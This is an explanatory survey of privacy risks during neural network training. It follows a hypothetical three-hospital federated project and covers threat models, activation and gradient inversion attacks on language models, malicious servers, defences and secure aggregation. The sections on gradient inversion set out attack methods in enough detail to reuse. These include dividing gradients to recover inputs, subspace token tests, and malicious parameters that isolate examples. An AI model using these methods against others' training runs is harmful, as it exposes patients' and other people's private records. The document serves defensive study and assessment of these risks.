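# Protecting Training Data While a Neural Network Is Being Trained

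## Listing who can see what during training

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it does well on a collection of examples. These may be bank transactions or medical records, whose owners usually care who reads them. During training, well before anyone releases a model, several outsiders may be able to read the examples, including the company that owns the machines and the partners in a joint project. Protecting the data starts with listing where the examples exist in readable form and who can reach each place.

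In a hypothetical example, three hospitals want one language model that can extract diagnoses, drugs and test results from clinical notes, but their rules forbid them to pool the notes. Each hospital rents GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training) from a cloud company and loads the same openly available model with 8 billion parameters. It then uses its own notes to train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters trained instead of the whole model. A coordinating server collects the three adapters, averages them and sends the average back to the hospitals for another round. This method, in which participants keep their data and send only model updates, is called federated learning.

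In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar setup. They treated three collections of clinical text from different institutions as separate sites and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model, to mark medical terms and the relations between them. In their two-site experiment, the federated model scored 0.860 out of 1 at finding relations in notes from the MIMIC-III hospital database, while models trained at a single site averaged 0.648. Sending adapters instead of full models cut the traffic by 98.5%, but the adapters are still computed from the patients' notes.

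### One training step

Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training large models on many GPUs, divides a training step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimization step. Before the forward pass, the program reads a batch of notes from a disk into host memory, the working memory of the server's main processor, and cuts the text into tokens, the word fragments a language model works with. Tokenizing doesn't conceal the text, since anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn the tokens back into words. The program then sends the tokens over PCIe, the link between the main processor and the GPU, into the GPU's memory.

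In the forward pass, the GPU runs the batch through the model's layers. Each layer produces a grid of numbers, called activations or hidden states, and the GPU keeps most of them for the backward pass. By Hugging Face's formula, training a whole model with Llama-3.1-8B's dimensions on one 2,048-token note, perhaps ten kilobytes of text, leaves about 30 GB of activations. Most training software discards some activations and recomputes them later, which reduces the amount in memory at any moment but not the total an observer could collect over time.

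The text given to a language model can be recovered from its activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard transformer, the design behind GPT and Llama, two different texts almost surely produce different activations, both at the start of training and after any finite number of steps. The proof does not cover deliberate rounding of the numbers, but billions of comparisons on six models found no two texts with the same activations. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the text one token at a time. The activation at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so SIPIT tries vocabulary entries at the first position until one reproduces the observed activation, fixes that token, and moves to the second.

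Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, measured how well input text can be recovered from the activations of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The most thorough version of their own method recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token passages exactly. The published SIPIT code recovered all 100 of the passages they gave it, at 0.65 seconds per token. Both methods need the model's parameters, which is a real obstacle for someone who intercepts activations on a network. It is hardly an obstacle for someone who reads the memory of a training machine, because the parameters are stored next to the activations. Ten tokens is short, and it is less certain how much computation it would take to recover a long clinical note from a much larger model. Still, anyone protecting a training run should treat activations as if they were the notes themselves.

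The backward pass goes from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, a list of numbers that indicate how to change each parameter to reduce the error on the batch. Gradients build up in GPU memory as the activations clear. They look even less like text than activations do, but they also depend on the training examples, and gradient inversion can often reconstruct the examples from the gradients.

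Finally, the optimizer uses the gradient to update the parameters. Adam, a common optimizer, also keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of past gradients and one of their squares, so traces of earlier batches stay in memory after the batches themselves are gone.

Larger jobs also expose data on the connections between GPUs. Training every parameter of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 128 GB of memory by Hugging Face's figures, or 16 bytes per parameter for the parameters themselves, their gradients and the optimizer states. An H100, a widely used NVIDIA data-center GPU, holds 80 GB, so several GPUs share the work and pass activations or gradients to one another over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs, or over a network. The hospitals avoid most of this by training adapters.

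The program also saves checkpoints, copies of the parameters and usually of the optimizer states, so that a crash does not cost the whole run. These go to disk and tend to outlive the run. A pair of them can reveal more than either one alone. In plain gradient descent each step subtracts the gradient g times a fixed learning rate η from the parameters θ:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · g(t)

Anyone who holds the parameters from before and after a step can therefore compute the gradient as (θ(t) − θ(t+1)) / η. Most training programs save checkpoints far less often than every step, so the difference between two checkpoints combines the updates from many batches.

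### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Security engineers sort data into three states. Data at rest are in storage, data in transit are moving across a network, and data in use are being processed.

Good protection exists for stored data and for data sent over a network. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) name the usual tools in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's protected GPU mode: LUKS, the standard disk encryption on Linux, and TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. Neither protects data while the machine is computing on it. Ordinary processors work on unencrypted numbers, so the machine has to decrypt the hospital's notes first, and code and data must be in the GPU's memory as plaintext while the GPU runs. Disk encryption protects the hospital against someone who steals the disk, but not against someone who can read the running machine's memory, who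 can often find the disk key there too.

Disk encryption and TLS no longer protect data once the main processor has decrypted it, including when it moves between chips over PCIe and NVLink. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) points out that when a company runs a language model without special protection, prompts and model weights are in plaintext in host memory and on these links. The paper covers inference, the use of a finished model, but training uses the same parts and also sends gradients through them. Trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-isolated areas of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter, are designed to protect this data.

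### The observers

| Observer | In the hospital case | What it can read if nobody adds protection |
|---|---|---|
| Other participants | The other two hospitals | The averaged adapter, every round |
| The server that combines updates | The coordinator | Each hospital's adapter, every round |
| The cloud operator | The company that rents out the GPUs | Notes, activations, gradients, checkpoints |
| Another tenant | A different customer on the same server | Nothing directly, but timing effects, and more if isolation fails |
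| Someone with physical access | A technician in the data center | Traffic on the links between chips |
| A hired computing party | A firm that runs part of the computation | Whatever the hospitals send it |
| A holder of every checkpoint | Anyone who can open the run's storage | The path of the parameters over the whole run |
| A holder of the final model alone | A fourth hospital that receives the result | The final parameters |

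The other hospitals can work out more than the average. If the average weights the three adapters equally, a hospital can triple it and subtract its own adapter to get the sum of the other two. Two hospitals that cooperate can subtract both of their adapters and get the third one's exactly.

What the coordinator can see depends largely on who supplies the training software. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) contrasts central training, where the host reads the data directly, with federated training, where the server has to infer private information from the updates. Federated training exposes less, but only if the server receives nothing except the updates. In the setting of *DataGuard* (2026), the coordinator also controls the training program that the hospitals run. That program could send out the raw notes, and protecting the updates would not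 prevent this.

The cloud operator is the strongest observer in the table. Gu and colleagues assume an adversary who may control the boot firmware, the host operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine among customers). That adversary can also replace a GPU's firmware or move the GPU from one customer's virtual machine to another's. An employee with administrator rights, or an intruder who has stolen them, has much the same powers as the operator.

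Someone with physical access can also tap wires, including PCIe links. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the NVLink connections between H100s stay unprotected even in NVIDIA's protected mode, and that the next GPU generation fixes this. Gu and colleagues leave probing inside the chip package out of scope because it is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

Other tenants can see the data only if isolation fails, which does happen. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, an attack that corrupts a GPU's records of where data are stored and then lets the attacker read and change anything in its memory. EGI SVG's *HIGH risk GPUBreach vulnerability* (2026), an advisory for a European federation of research computing centers, describes the risk as limited to GPUs with GDDR6 memory and recommends against sharing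 GPUs between tenants. H100s use a different kind of memory, so this attack probably wouldn't affect the hospitals.

A training job can leak information even when it has a GPU to itself. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), the attacker and the victim have separate GPUs in one server, but the GPUs share host memory. The attacker times its own memory reads, which can slow down when the victim's GPU moves data. The timings reveal something about the victim's workload but none of its contents, which is much less than GPUBreach exposes.

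The last two rows match a distinction in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), a study of how to test private training. Its "full state" observer has the parameters from throughout training, and its "hidden state" observer has only the final ones. According to recent work cited in the paper, the hidden-state observer is closer to practice. That seems right for an outsider who downloads the finished model, but it doesn't fit the three hospitals, which each receive a new average every round and so are much closer to full-state observers.

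### Honest-but-curious and malicious parties

How dangerous an observer is depends partly on whether it follows the agreed protocol. An honest-but-curious party, also called semi-honest, follows the protocol but tries to learn from everything it sees. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way. For example, an honest-but-curious coordinator averages the adapters correctly and studies them afterwards, while a malicious one might send a single hospital a model altered to make the hospital's next update reveal more about its data.

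Protection against malicious parties requires extra computation, and software often leaves it off. *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of CrypTen, a library for secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. By default, CrypTen protects the data against one honest-but-curious party but omits the additional consistency checks needed for security against malicious parties. A vendor's statement that a run "uses MPC" is therefore not enough to tell whether the data is protected if one of the parties cheats.

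Whether the weaker assumption is good enough depends on who the parties are. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) adopts it for computing servers run by separate organizations, on the grounds that if such an organization cheated, the damage to its reputation and the legal trouble would outweigh any gain. This reasoning is plausible for a firm that three hospitals have hired under contract, but it hardly applies to an intruder on the firm's servers. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), a report from the security company Oligo, describes attackers who took data from live AI workloads on computing clusters that their owners had left open to the internet.

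### Input privacy and output privacy

Someone who has only the final model poses a separate threat, because they need no access to the training run. Two kinds of leak matter most here. One is membership inference, which *State-of-the-Art Approaches to Enhancing Privacy Preservation of Machine Learning Datasets* (Zhang and Li, 2024) defines as working out whether a given record was in the training data. If the hospitals had trained only on notes from cancer wards, learning that a patient's notes were included would reveal that patient's probable diagnosis.

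Data reconstruction recovers whole training records or parts of them. According to *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, from the US standards agency NIST, trained models can leak whole images and snippets of text.

The two threats call for different guarantees. Input privacy means that nobody learns another party's data by taking part in or hosting the computation. Output privacy means that the released model reveals little about any single record. NIST's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* assigns cryptographic protection of the updates to input privacy and differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the distribution of a result, to output privacy.

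Neither guarantee implies the other. Even if the hospitals hid every adapter perfectly, the finished model could still repeat a sentence from a patient's file. The coordinator could make the model safer to release by adding enough noise to each average before sending it out, but would still have read every adapter.

What counts as output also depends on how training works. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* requires differential privacy for everything the servers release, and its outside adversary can see gradients released during training as well as query the finished model. By that standard, every average the coordinator returns to the hospitals is an output, and an output privacy guarantee must cover all the rounds together.

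## Estimating what shared gradients reveal

In the hospital example, the coordinator receives only updates computed from clinical notes. How much of a note it can recover depends on the batch, the model, how the hospitals train and what else the coordinator knows. The results of published attacks range from exact copies to nothing recognizable, and the arithmetic of a single neuron explains much of this variation.

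### Why a gradient carries its example

A linear neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and adds one more number, the bias. With inputs x, weights w and bias b, its output is w · x + b. The backward pass produces an error signal d for the neuron, which measures how fast the error L would change if the output rose slightly. The gradients follow directly:

∂L/∂w = d · x

∂L/∂b = d

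Suppose a participant trains on the input (2, 5) and the error signal is 0.4. It sends a weight gradient of (0.8, 2.0) and a bias gradient of 0.4. The server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient and gets (2, 5), the exact input. The server doesn't need to know the weights, the correct answer for the example or anything about the rest of the network. The division fails only if the error signal is zero.

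If the batch also contains a second example, with input (8, 1) and error signal 0.2, that example's weight gradient is (1.6, 0.2). The participant sends only the sums, (2.4, 2.2) for the weights and 0.6 for the bias. Dividing the weight sum by the bias sum gives (4, 3.67), a weighted average of the two inputs in which the first counts twice as much because its error signal is twice as large. Countless other pairs of inputs would give the same average.

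Averaging gradients over a large batch protects privacy less than it seems to, because a real layer has thousands of neurons. Each neuron has its own error signals, so each yields a different weighted average of the same inputs. The server doesn't know the weights, but the averages together still narrow down what the inputs could have been.

### Searching for data that fit the gradient

Most attacks on images don't divide anything. They look for data that would have produced the gradient the server saw. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, give the general form, where θ stands for the model's parameters, (x*, y*) for the real example and its label, and D for a measure of distance:

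find the x and y that minimize D( ∇L(x, y), ∇L(x*, y*) ), with both gradients taken at θ

The attacker starts with a guess, such as random pixels, and computes the shared model's gradient for it. It then adjusts the guess to bring that gradient closer to the observed one, and repeats this thousands of times. This requires the model's design, its current parameters and the participant's gradient, all of which the coordinator of a federation already has.

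Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) and released code for small image networks. Geiping and colleagues (2020) made it work on higher-resolution images and on ResNets, a much deeper family of networks. They compared only the directions of the two gradients, not their sizes, and penalized images whose neighboring pixels differ sharply, which steers the search away from guesses that look like static.

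Text is harder to search for because there is nothing halfway between two words. An attacker can instead adjust embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and then pick the real token nearest to each one. This tends to produce the right words in the wrong order. LAMP, by Balunović and colleagues (2022), alternated between adjusting the embeddings and randomly reordering the words, and used a separate language model to score how natural each order was.

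DAGER, by Petrov and colleagues (2024), gave up matching gradients and used the linear layers directly. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, set out the result it rests on. In the attention part of a transformer, the layer that computes "queries" has the weight gradient

∂L/∂W = Zᵀ · ∂L/∂Q

Here Z has one row for each token in the batch, and each row is the list of numbers that represents that token at this layer. Q is the layer's output. The single neuron's rule also applies to many inputs and many neurons, so every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the token rows. If the batch has fewer tokens than there are numbers in a row, and the error signals are varied enough, the columns span the same subspace as the tokens.

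The attacker can therefore check whether each vocabulary token's vector lies in that subspace. The check is useless in the two-number example because (2, 5) and (8, 1) span the whole plane, so every candidate would pass. In a model that uses 4,096 numbers per token, a batch of 100 tokens spans only 100 of 4,096 dimensions, so a wrong token's vector is very unlikely to lie in the subspace by chance. DAGER then extends each sentence from left to right, using the same property of GPT-style models that SIPIT uses to recover text from activations.

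### Recovery scores on language models

Researchers usually score recovered text with ROUGE. ROUGE-1 measures how many tokens the original and the reconstruction share, in any order, and ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighboring tokens. Both run from 0 to 100 here.

In *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024) used an attack called GRAB on BERT-base, a 110-million-parameter model that classifies text. GRAB alternates a continuous search with a systematic search over word orders. From one batch of two sentences, it recovered "mary is shorter than five feet" exactly, but it recovered "was the child running to the car?" in the wrong order, as "was running to the car the child?". The attack from *Deep Leakage from Gradients* recovered almost nothing from the same batch.

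SOMP (Li and Li, 2026) is designed for batches of long documents, where DAGER struggles. It uses the gradient to shortlist tokens, builds many candidate sentences from them, and computes the gradient each candidate would have produced. It then picks the few candidates whose gradients best add up to the observed one. In tests on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using film reviews of up to 512 tokens, DAGER and SOMP did equally well with one review in the batch. With eight, SOMP's ROUGE-1 was 88.4 and DAGER's 69.3. With sixteen, SOMP scored 76.4 and DAGER 31.6 on a metric that the paper labels ROUGE-L in one table and ROUGE-2 in another. Li and Li report that SOMP still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128 reviews.

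TIGER replaces DAGER's yes-or-no test with a distance. It adjusts a token's embedding to bring the model's representations of it in the first 15 layers as close as possible to the subspaces found in the gradient. This helps when gradients are slightly inaccurate. In tests by Kalikman and colleagues, rounding gradients to BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, reduced DAGER's score to zero, while TIGER's ROUGE-1 on batches of four passages fell only from 99.1 to 94.5. Testing a setup with DAGER alone could therefore lead someone to conclude wrongly that this rounding protects the data.

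| Attack | Model | Text | ROUGE-1, one example | ROUGE-1, largest batch with a stated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAB (Feng and colleagues) | BERT-base, 110 million parameters | Sentences of 5 to 9 words | 87.7 | 39.7 (128 sentences) |
| DAGER (rerun by Li and Li) | GPT-J, 6 billion | Reviews, up to 512 tokens | 99.2 | 69.3 (8 reviews) |
| SOMP (Li and Li) | GPT-J, 6 billion | Reviews, up to 512 tokens | 99.5 | 88.4 (8 reviews) |
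| TIGER (Kalikman and colleagues) | Gemma 3, 4 billion | 16-token passages | 98.8 | 92.2 (8 passages) |
| TIGER (Kalikman and colleagues) | EmbeddingGemma, 300 million | 16-token passages | 90.8 | 60.3 (16 passages) |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Feng and colleagues matched each original sentence with the reconstruction that fitted it best, so the same reconstruction could count more than once, while Kalikman and colleagues paired each reconstruction with a different original. Low scores also mean little. On EmbeddingGemma, LAMP's ROUGE-1 rose from 9.8 with one passage per batch to 23.3 with sixteen, although larger batches are harder to attack, probably because a larger batch offers more common words to match by chance.

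These attacks need little computing power. SOMP took 11 to 22 minutes to attack a batch of sixteen reviews on GPT-2, using a consumer graphics card.

### Conditions that help or hinder the attacker

**Batch size and length.** Attacks built on the subspace test are limited by the total number of tokens in the batch. As that number approaches the number of values per token, the subspace fills the whole space and the test stops excluding anything. Kalikman and colleagues acknowledge this limit for TIGER. Llama-3.1-8B, the hospitals' model, uses 4,096 values per token, so a batch of two 2,048-token notes would reach the limit. SOMP's results suggest the limit is somewhat soft, since the tokens in sixteen long reviews can also outnumber GPT-J's 4,096 values per token. But SOMP relies on the language model's estimates of which sentences are likely, and film reviews contain many predictable phrases.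 The sensitive parts of a clinical note, such as a name or an unusual dose, are probably the least predictable.

The way a batch's tokens are divided into passages also affects how much an attacker can recover. Kalikman and colleagues added a small amount of noise to the gradients and compared batches of 128 tokens. TIGER scored 91.2 on a single 128-token passage and 39.7 on eight 16-token passages. With several passages, the attacker has to find the first token of each one without any context, and a wrong first token usually ruins the rest of that passage.

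**Several local steps.** Participants usually train for many steps before they send anything, so the server sees only the total change in the parameters. Li and Li tested this with GPT-2 and short film-review sentences. SOMP's ROUGE-1 was 99.1 after two passes over the participant's data and still 95.7 after twenty. The low learning rate probably explains this, because when the parameters barely move, the total change is close to a multiple of a single gradient computed on all the participant's data. Consistent with that, recovery was slightly easier with a tenfold lower learning rate or with larger mini-batches, which mean fewer steps. The paper doesn't give the number of sentences each participant held. A hospital would train on thousands of notes between updates, and the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could separate them. However, *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion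 Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that attackers have begun to combine what leaks over several communication rounds.

**Frozen layers.** The embedding layer is a table with one row per vocabulary token, and a training step gives a nonzero gradient only to the rows for tokens in the batch. Anyone who sees that gradient can tell which tokens the batch contained. Freezing the table, which keeps it unchanged during training, closes this leak with almost no drawback, and Feng and colleagues treat it as normal practice. They also turned on dropout, which switches off random neurons in each step so that the attacker can't reproduce the participant's calculation exactly. GRAB estimates the pattern of switched-off neurons along with the text. With both measures in place, it scored 87.7, as shown in the table, compared with 76.9 when it didn't estimate the pattern.

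Adapter training freezes much more of the network. A LoRA adapter consists of two thin matrices per layer, often only 8 or 16 columns wide. The gradient of such a matrix spans at most 8 or 16 dimensions, so the subspace test, applied directly, should fail for any batch with more tokens than that. This follows from the algebra, not from an experiment. The attacks in the table worked on gradients for full weight matrices, and a search that matches gradients doesn't depend on this limit. The hospitals' adapters probably leak less than full updates would, but the evidence here doesn't show how much less.

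**Labels and lengths.** Early attacks on text assumed that the server knew the correct label and exact length of every sentence. These assumptions matter little. On batches of 32 sentences, GRAB scored 54.9 when it had both and 53.8 when it had only the length of the longest sentence. On smaller batches, it sometimes did better without the lengths.

**Prior data.** For text, the attacker seems to need only a rough idea of what language looks like. TIGER starts from statistics about which embeddings appear at each position. Its score was almost the same whether these came from Wikipedia or film reviews (54.9 against 55.4), but fell to 24.3 when it started from unstructured random numbers. For images, the strongest results often depend on a model trained on similar pictures. Valadi and colleagues point out that a server in a privacy-sensitive federation may not have a suitable one, though the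 coordinator of a medical imaging project might well have one.

### Servers that alter the model

Everything so far assumes an honest-but-curious server. A malicious server can choose parameters that undo the averaging. In the two-example batch, suppose the neuron passes its output on only when it is positive, as many do. The server sets the neuron's weights to (1, 0) and its bias to −5, so the output is the first input minus 5. For (2, 5) the output is −3, so the neuron stays off and contributes no gradient. For (8, 1) it is 3. The participant's summed gradient now contains only the second example, and the ratio is exactly (8, 1).

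With a wide layer of such neurons, each with a different threshold, a server can single out many examples at once. Valadi and colleagues describe this family of attacks, which recovers inputs by a formula and usually requires the server to change the model or the training procedure. Other attacks leave the architecture alone. One cited in *No More Guessing* (2026), by Wen and colleagues, alters the parameters so that one example's gradient outweighs those of the rest of a large batch. Another, LOKI, sends different participants differently altered models, which keeps their gradients apart even when secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum. Fowl and colleagues' Decepticons recovers text from GPT-2 by sending out malicious parameters.

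These attacks depend much less on luck than passive ones do, and large batches are a poor defense against them. According to Valadi and colleagues, however, participants can detect the manipulation by inspecting the model they receive or the gradients it produces. Feng and colleagues note that nobody had evaluated Decepticons against active detection, so it was unclear how well such detection would work. It also can't protect participants that don't use it, such as a hospital that runs whatever the coordinator sends without inspecting it.

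### Evidence that the threat is narrower

The studies above show that gradients can leak training data. Several researchers have asked whether attacks still work when models are trained as they are in practice. *SPEAR++*, a 2025 study that scales up an attack by an honest-but-curious server, says it is "poorly understood" when such attacks are a realistic threat.

Valadi and colleagues ran the most direct test, on images. They gave the attacker some generous advantages: it knew the labels, and the participants trained without dropout. They also strengthened the attack against batch normalization, a common component that rescales activations using the mean and variance of the current batch. Participants share only running averages of these statistics, which by default combine 90% of the old value with 10% of the new one. The server knows the old value because it sent it out, so it can solve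 for the batch's own statistics:

batch value = (new average − 0.9 × old average) / 0.1

The attacker can then require its reconstruction to have the same statistics. Even so, three object detectors resisted the attack when participants trained in the normal way. One of them, YOLOv8-nano, became vulnerable only when participants trained in inference mode, which uses fixed statistics. Image classifiers were more resistant when their architectures were closer to those companies deploy. The paper concludes that this kind of reconstruction is unlikely for modern, performance-optimized image models, even with a single image in the batch.

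This result deserves weight, but it covers only honest-but-curious servers and excludes attackers who have a model trained on similar data. Valadi and colleagues leave open whether it holds for other kinds of data, and the language-model results suggest that it doesn't hold for text. A sentence consists of tokens from a known list, which an attacker can often test one at a time, whereas an attacker reconstructing an image has millions of possible values to adjust and can't confirm any of them separately.

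A failed attack is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. For YOLOv8-nano, the quantity that the attacker minimizes varied by only about one part in ten billion along the path to the real image. Single-precision calculations couldn't capture this variation, so the attack appeared to fail, but it worked in double precision. Valadi and colleagues built a test to distinguish a real absence of information from a search that got stuck. The test moves in steps from a blank guess toward the true image and checks at each step whether that direction beats random ones. It needs about 4,000 passes through the model, compared with about 100,000 for a full attack with tuning. Because the test requires the true data, a hospital can use it to assess its own risk, but an attacker can't use it.

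Such assessments can affect whether a project continues. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the locally trained weights might contain personal information that a gradient inversion attack could expose, and the providers did not extend the project. The pilot used tables of patient data, which the image and text experiments do not cover.

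### Defenses without a formal guarantee

The simplest defenses alter the gradient before the participant shares it. One is to add random noise, though this gives a provable limit on leakage only as part of differential privacy. Another is to compress the gradient, which many federations already do to save bandwidth.

Feng and colleagues tested pruning, which sets a share of the gradient's entries to zero. With 75% of the entries gone, the best version of LAMP fell to a ROUGE-1 of 27.9, and with 99% gone it recovered nothing. GRAB still scored 85.9 with 99% gone, because the server can see which entries are zero and GRAB zeroes the same entries in its own trial gradients before comparing. Pruning also lowered the model's quality score (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect) from 0.77 to 0.45.

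Pruning fails against DAGER as well. In *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that DAGER's ROUGE-1 on short Enron emails with Llama-3.1-8B was 90 with or without 99% pruning. Their own defense, GHOST, changes the training text instead of the gradient. For each token, it looks for substitutes with nearby embeddings but different meanings, then picks the ones that change the model's internal activations least. The participant trains on the resulting text. In one example, "The compromise apparently ends six months of stalled negotiations" becomes "Becauseromising bizarre concluded THREE kilometers had discouraged tensions".

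An attacker who inverts the gradient then gets the scrambled text. Across the attacks tested, ROUGE-1 against the original text was between 1 and 8. It rose to at most 29 for an attacker who had recovered the scrambled text perfectly, knew the whole procedure, and tried to reverse the substitutions. How much the scrambling hurts the model varies a lot. On a two-way sentiment task, accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.92 for the largest DeBERTa model and from 0.92 to 0.82 for BERT-base. For Llama-3.1-8B on the Enron emails, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 6.5 to 10.9. The experiments covered classification and text generation. The method may work less well for extracting drug names from notes, because there the exact words are the answer.

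GHOST's theorem "Effective defense against GIAs" (gradient inversion attacks) doesn't establish privacy, because it shows only that the difference between the original and scrambled gradients stays below some constant. A defender needs a guarantee that the difference is at least a certain size. The evidence that GHOST protects data is therefore that a handful of attacks failed, most of them designed before it existed.

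InstaHide is the best-known warning about relying on that kind of evidence. Huang, Song, Li and Arora proposed it in 2020 as a way to train on disguised images. It blends each private image with several others and randomly flips the signs of the pixel values. Carlini and colleagues broke it the same year and recovered recognizable versions of the originals, including those in a public challenge that InstaHide's designers had set. Flipping a pixel value's sign doesn't change its size, so the attack discards the signs. It then works out which disguised images share an original and solves for the originals that best fit the whole group. Each private image appears in many blends during training, and each blend gives the attacker another equation.

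Carlini and colleagues also proved that a method that disguises each example separately and then trains in the normal way can't meet the strict standard of making two possible datasets indistinguishable while still producing a useful model. GHOST also rewrites each example before an ordinary training step, so this result is a reason not to treat low recovery scores as a guarantee, though it doesn't mean that someone will reverse GHOST's substitutions.

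## Hiding individual updates with secure aggregation

In the hospital example, the coordinator needs only the average of the hospitals' adapters, which it can compute from their sum. Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets a server learn the sum of the participants' updates without learning any individual update. Unlike pruning or scrambling text, it leaves training almost unchanged, and its security is supported by a proof rather than by a list of failed attacks.

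Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) introduced the standard protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. They designed it at Google for training on phones, which drop off the network without warning and can't contact one another directly.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold updates of 3, 5 and 7. (A real update is a list of millions of numbers, and the protocol treats each number the same way.) Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, called a mask: 10 for A and B, 4 for A and C, and 6 for B and C. Within each pair, the hospital that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask and the other subtracts it:

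A sends 3 + 10 + 4 = 17

B sends 5 − 10 + 6 = 1

C sends 7 − 4 − 6 = −3

The server adds the three messages and gets 15, which is 3 + 5 + 7. It can't recover the individual updates, because updates of 1, 2 and 12 with masks of 10, 6 and 9 would have produced the same three messages.

The real protocol uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. With a limit of 100, C sends 97 instead of −3, and the server's total of 115 wraps around to 15. Because of the wrapping, a masked value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the update was. Participants must first round their updates to whole numbers. Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026) found in *DisAgg* that this rounding does negligible harm to the model if the limit is large enough, typically 2³² or more.

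A mask has to be as long as the update, so sending masks would use a lot of bandwidth. Instead, each participant creates a private key and a public key and sends the public one to the others through the server. Any two participants can then compute the same secret, each from its own private key and the other's public key. This is Diffie-Hellman key agreement, and the server can't compute the secret from the public keys alone. A pseudorandom generator stretches the secret into a mask of any length, so both participants get the same mask without sending it.

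### Participants who drop out

If C goes offline after agreeing on the masks but before sending its message, the server's total is 17 + 1 = 18, which still includes the masks 4 and 6 that C's message would have canceled.

The protocol prepares for this with Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that any t pieces can rebuild it and fewer than t reveal nothing. Before sending its update, each participant splits its private key this way and gives the others one piece each, encrypted so that the server can pass the pieces on but not read them. When C drops out, the server collects t pieces of C's key from the remaining participants, rebuilds the key, recomputes the masks 4 and 6, and subtracts them. The result is 8, the sum of A's and B's updates.

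This repair creates a new risk, because C's message may only be late. If −3 arrives after the server has recomputed C's masks, the server can add 10 to recover C's update, 7. A dishonest server could do this deliberately by claiming that C had dropped out.

Each participant therefore also adds a self-mask that only it knows, and gives the others pieces of the seed that generates it. With self-masks of 2, 9 and 5, the hospitals send 19, 10 and 2. For each participant, the survivors give the server pieces of either that participant's private key or its self-mask seed, never both. If everyone stays, the server rebuilds the self-masks and subtracts them from the total, which gives 31 − 16 = 15. If C seems to have dropped out, the server rebuilds C's pairwise masks. If C's message then arrives late, the server can compute only 2 + 10 = 12, which is C's update of 7 plus a self-mask the server doesn't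 know.

A malicious server could still tell some participants that C had dropped out and others that it had survived, and so collect both kinds of pieces. In the version of the protocol for malicious servers, participants sign the list of survivors they received, and they continue only if at least t of them signed the same list. An honest participant signs one list, while a participant who colludes with the server may sign two. With n participants, c of them colluding, the server can collect at most n + c signatures, so it can't get t signatures on two different lists as long as

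2t > n + c

With three hospitals and no collusion, t = 2 is enough, and the run can continue if one hospital drops out. If one hospital might collude with the coordinator, t has to be 3 and no hospital can drop out.

The proof covers only privacy. A hospital can distort the model by sending double its real update or meaningless values, and the masks hide which hospital did it. Bonawitz and colleagues left this problem to future work.

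### Communication and computation costs

The keys and pieces exchanged in secure aggregation add little traffic when updates are large, because their size doesn't depend on the size of the model. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that 1,024 participants with updates of about a million 16-bit numbers would each transfer 1.73 times as much data as without protection. Most of the increase comes from sending each number in 26 bits instead of 16, since the sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers can need 26 bits.

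Computation adds more overhead, and the amount depends heavily on how many participants drop out. In tests with 500 participants and 100,000 numbers per update, each participant needed less than a second of computation. The server needed 2 seconds when everyone stayed, 62 seconds when 10% dropped out, and 143 seconds when 30% did. The server has to regenerate the masks that each missing participant shared with every remaining one, which comes to 22,500 masks when 50 of the 500 drop out.

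Secure aggregation adds little overhead in a small federation. *SecFD-FL* (2026), a system for forecasting demand at electric-vehicle chargers, has five participants and a model with 46,860 parameters. Masking takes each participant 10.4 milliseconds per round, and the one-time key exchange takes 640 bytes in total. Each hospital's adapter is much larger, with roughly 120 million numbers if it makes up 1.5% of the model. At the same speed per number, masking an adapter against two other hospitals would take about 13 seconds, which is short compared with hours of training.

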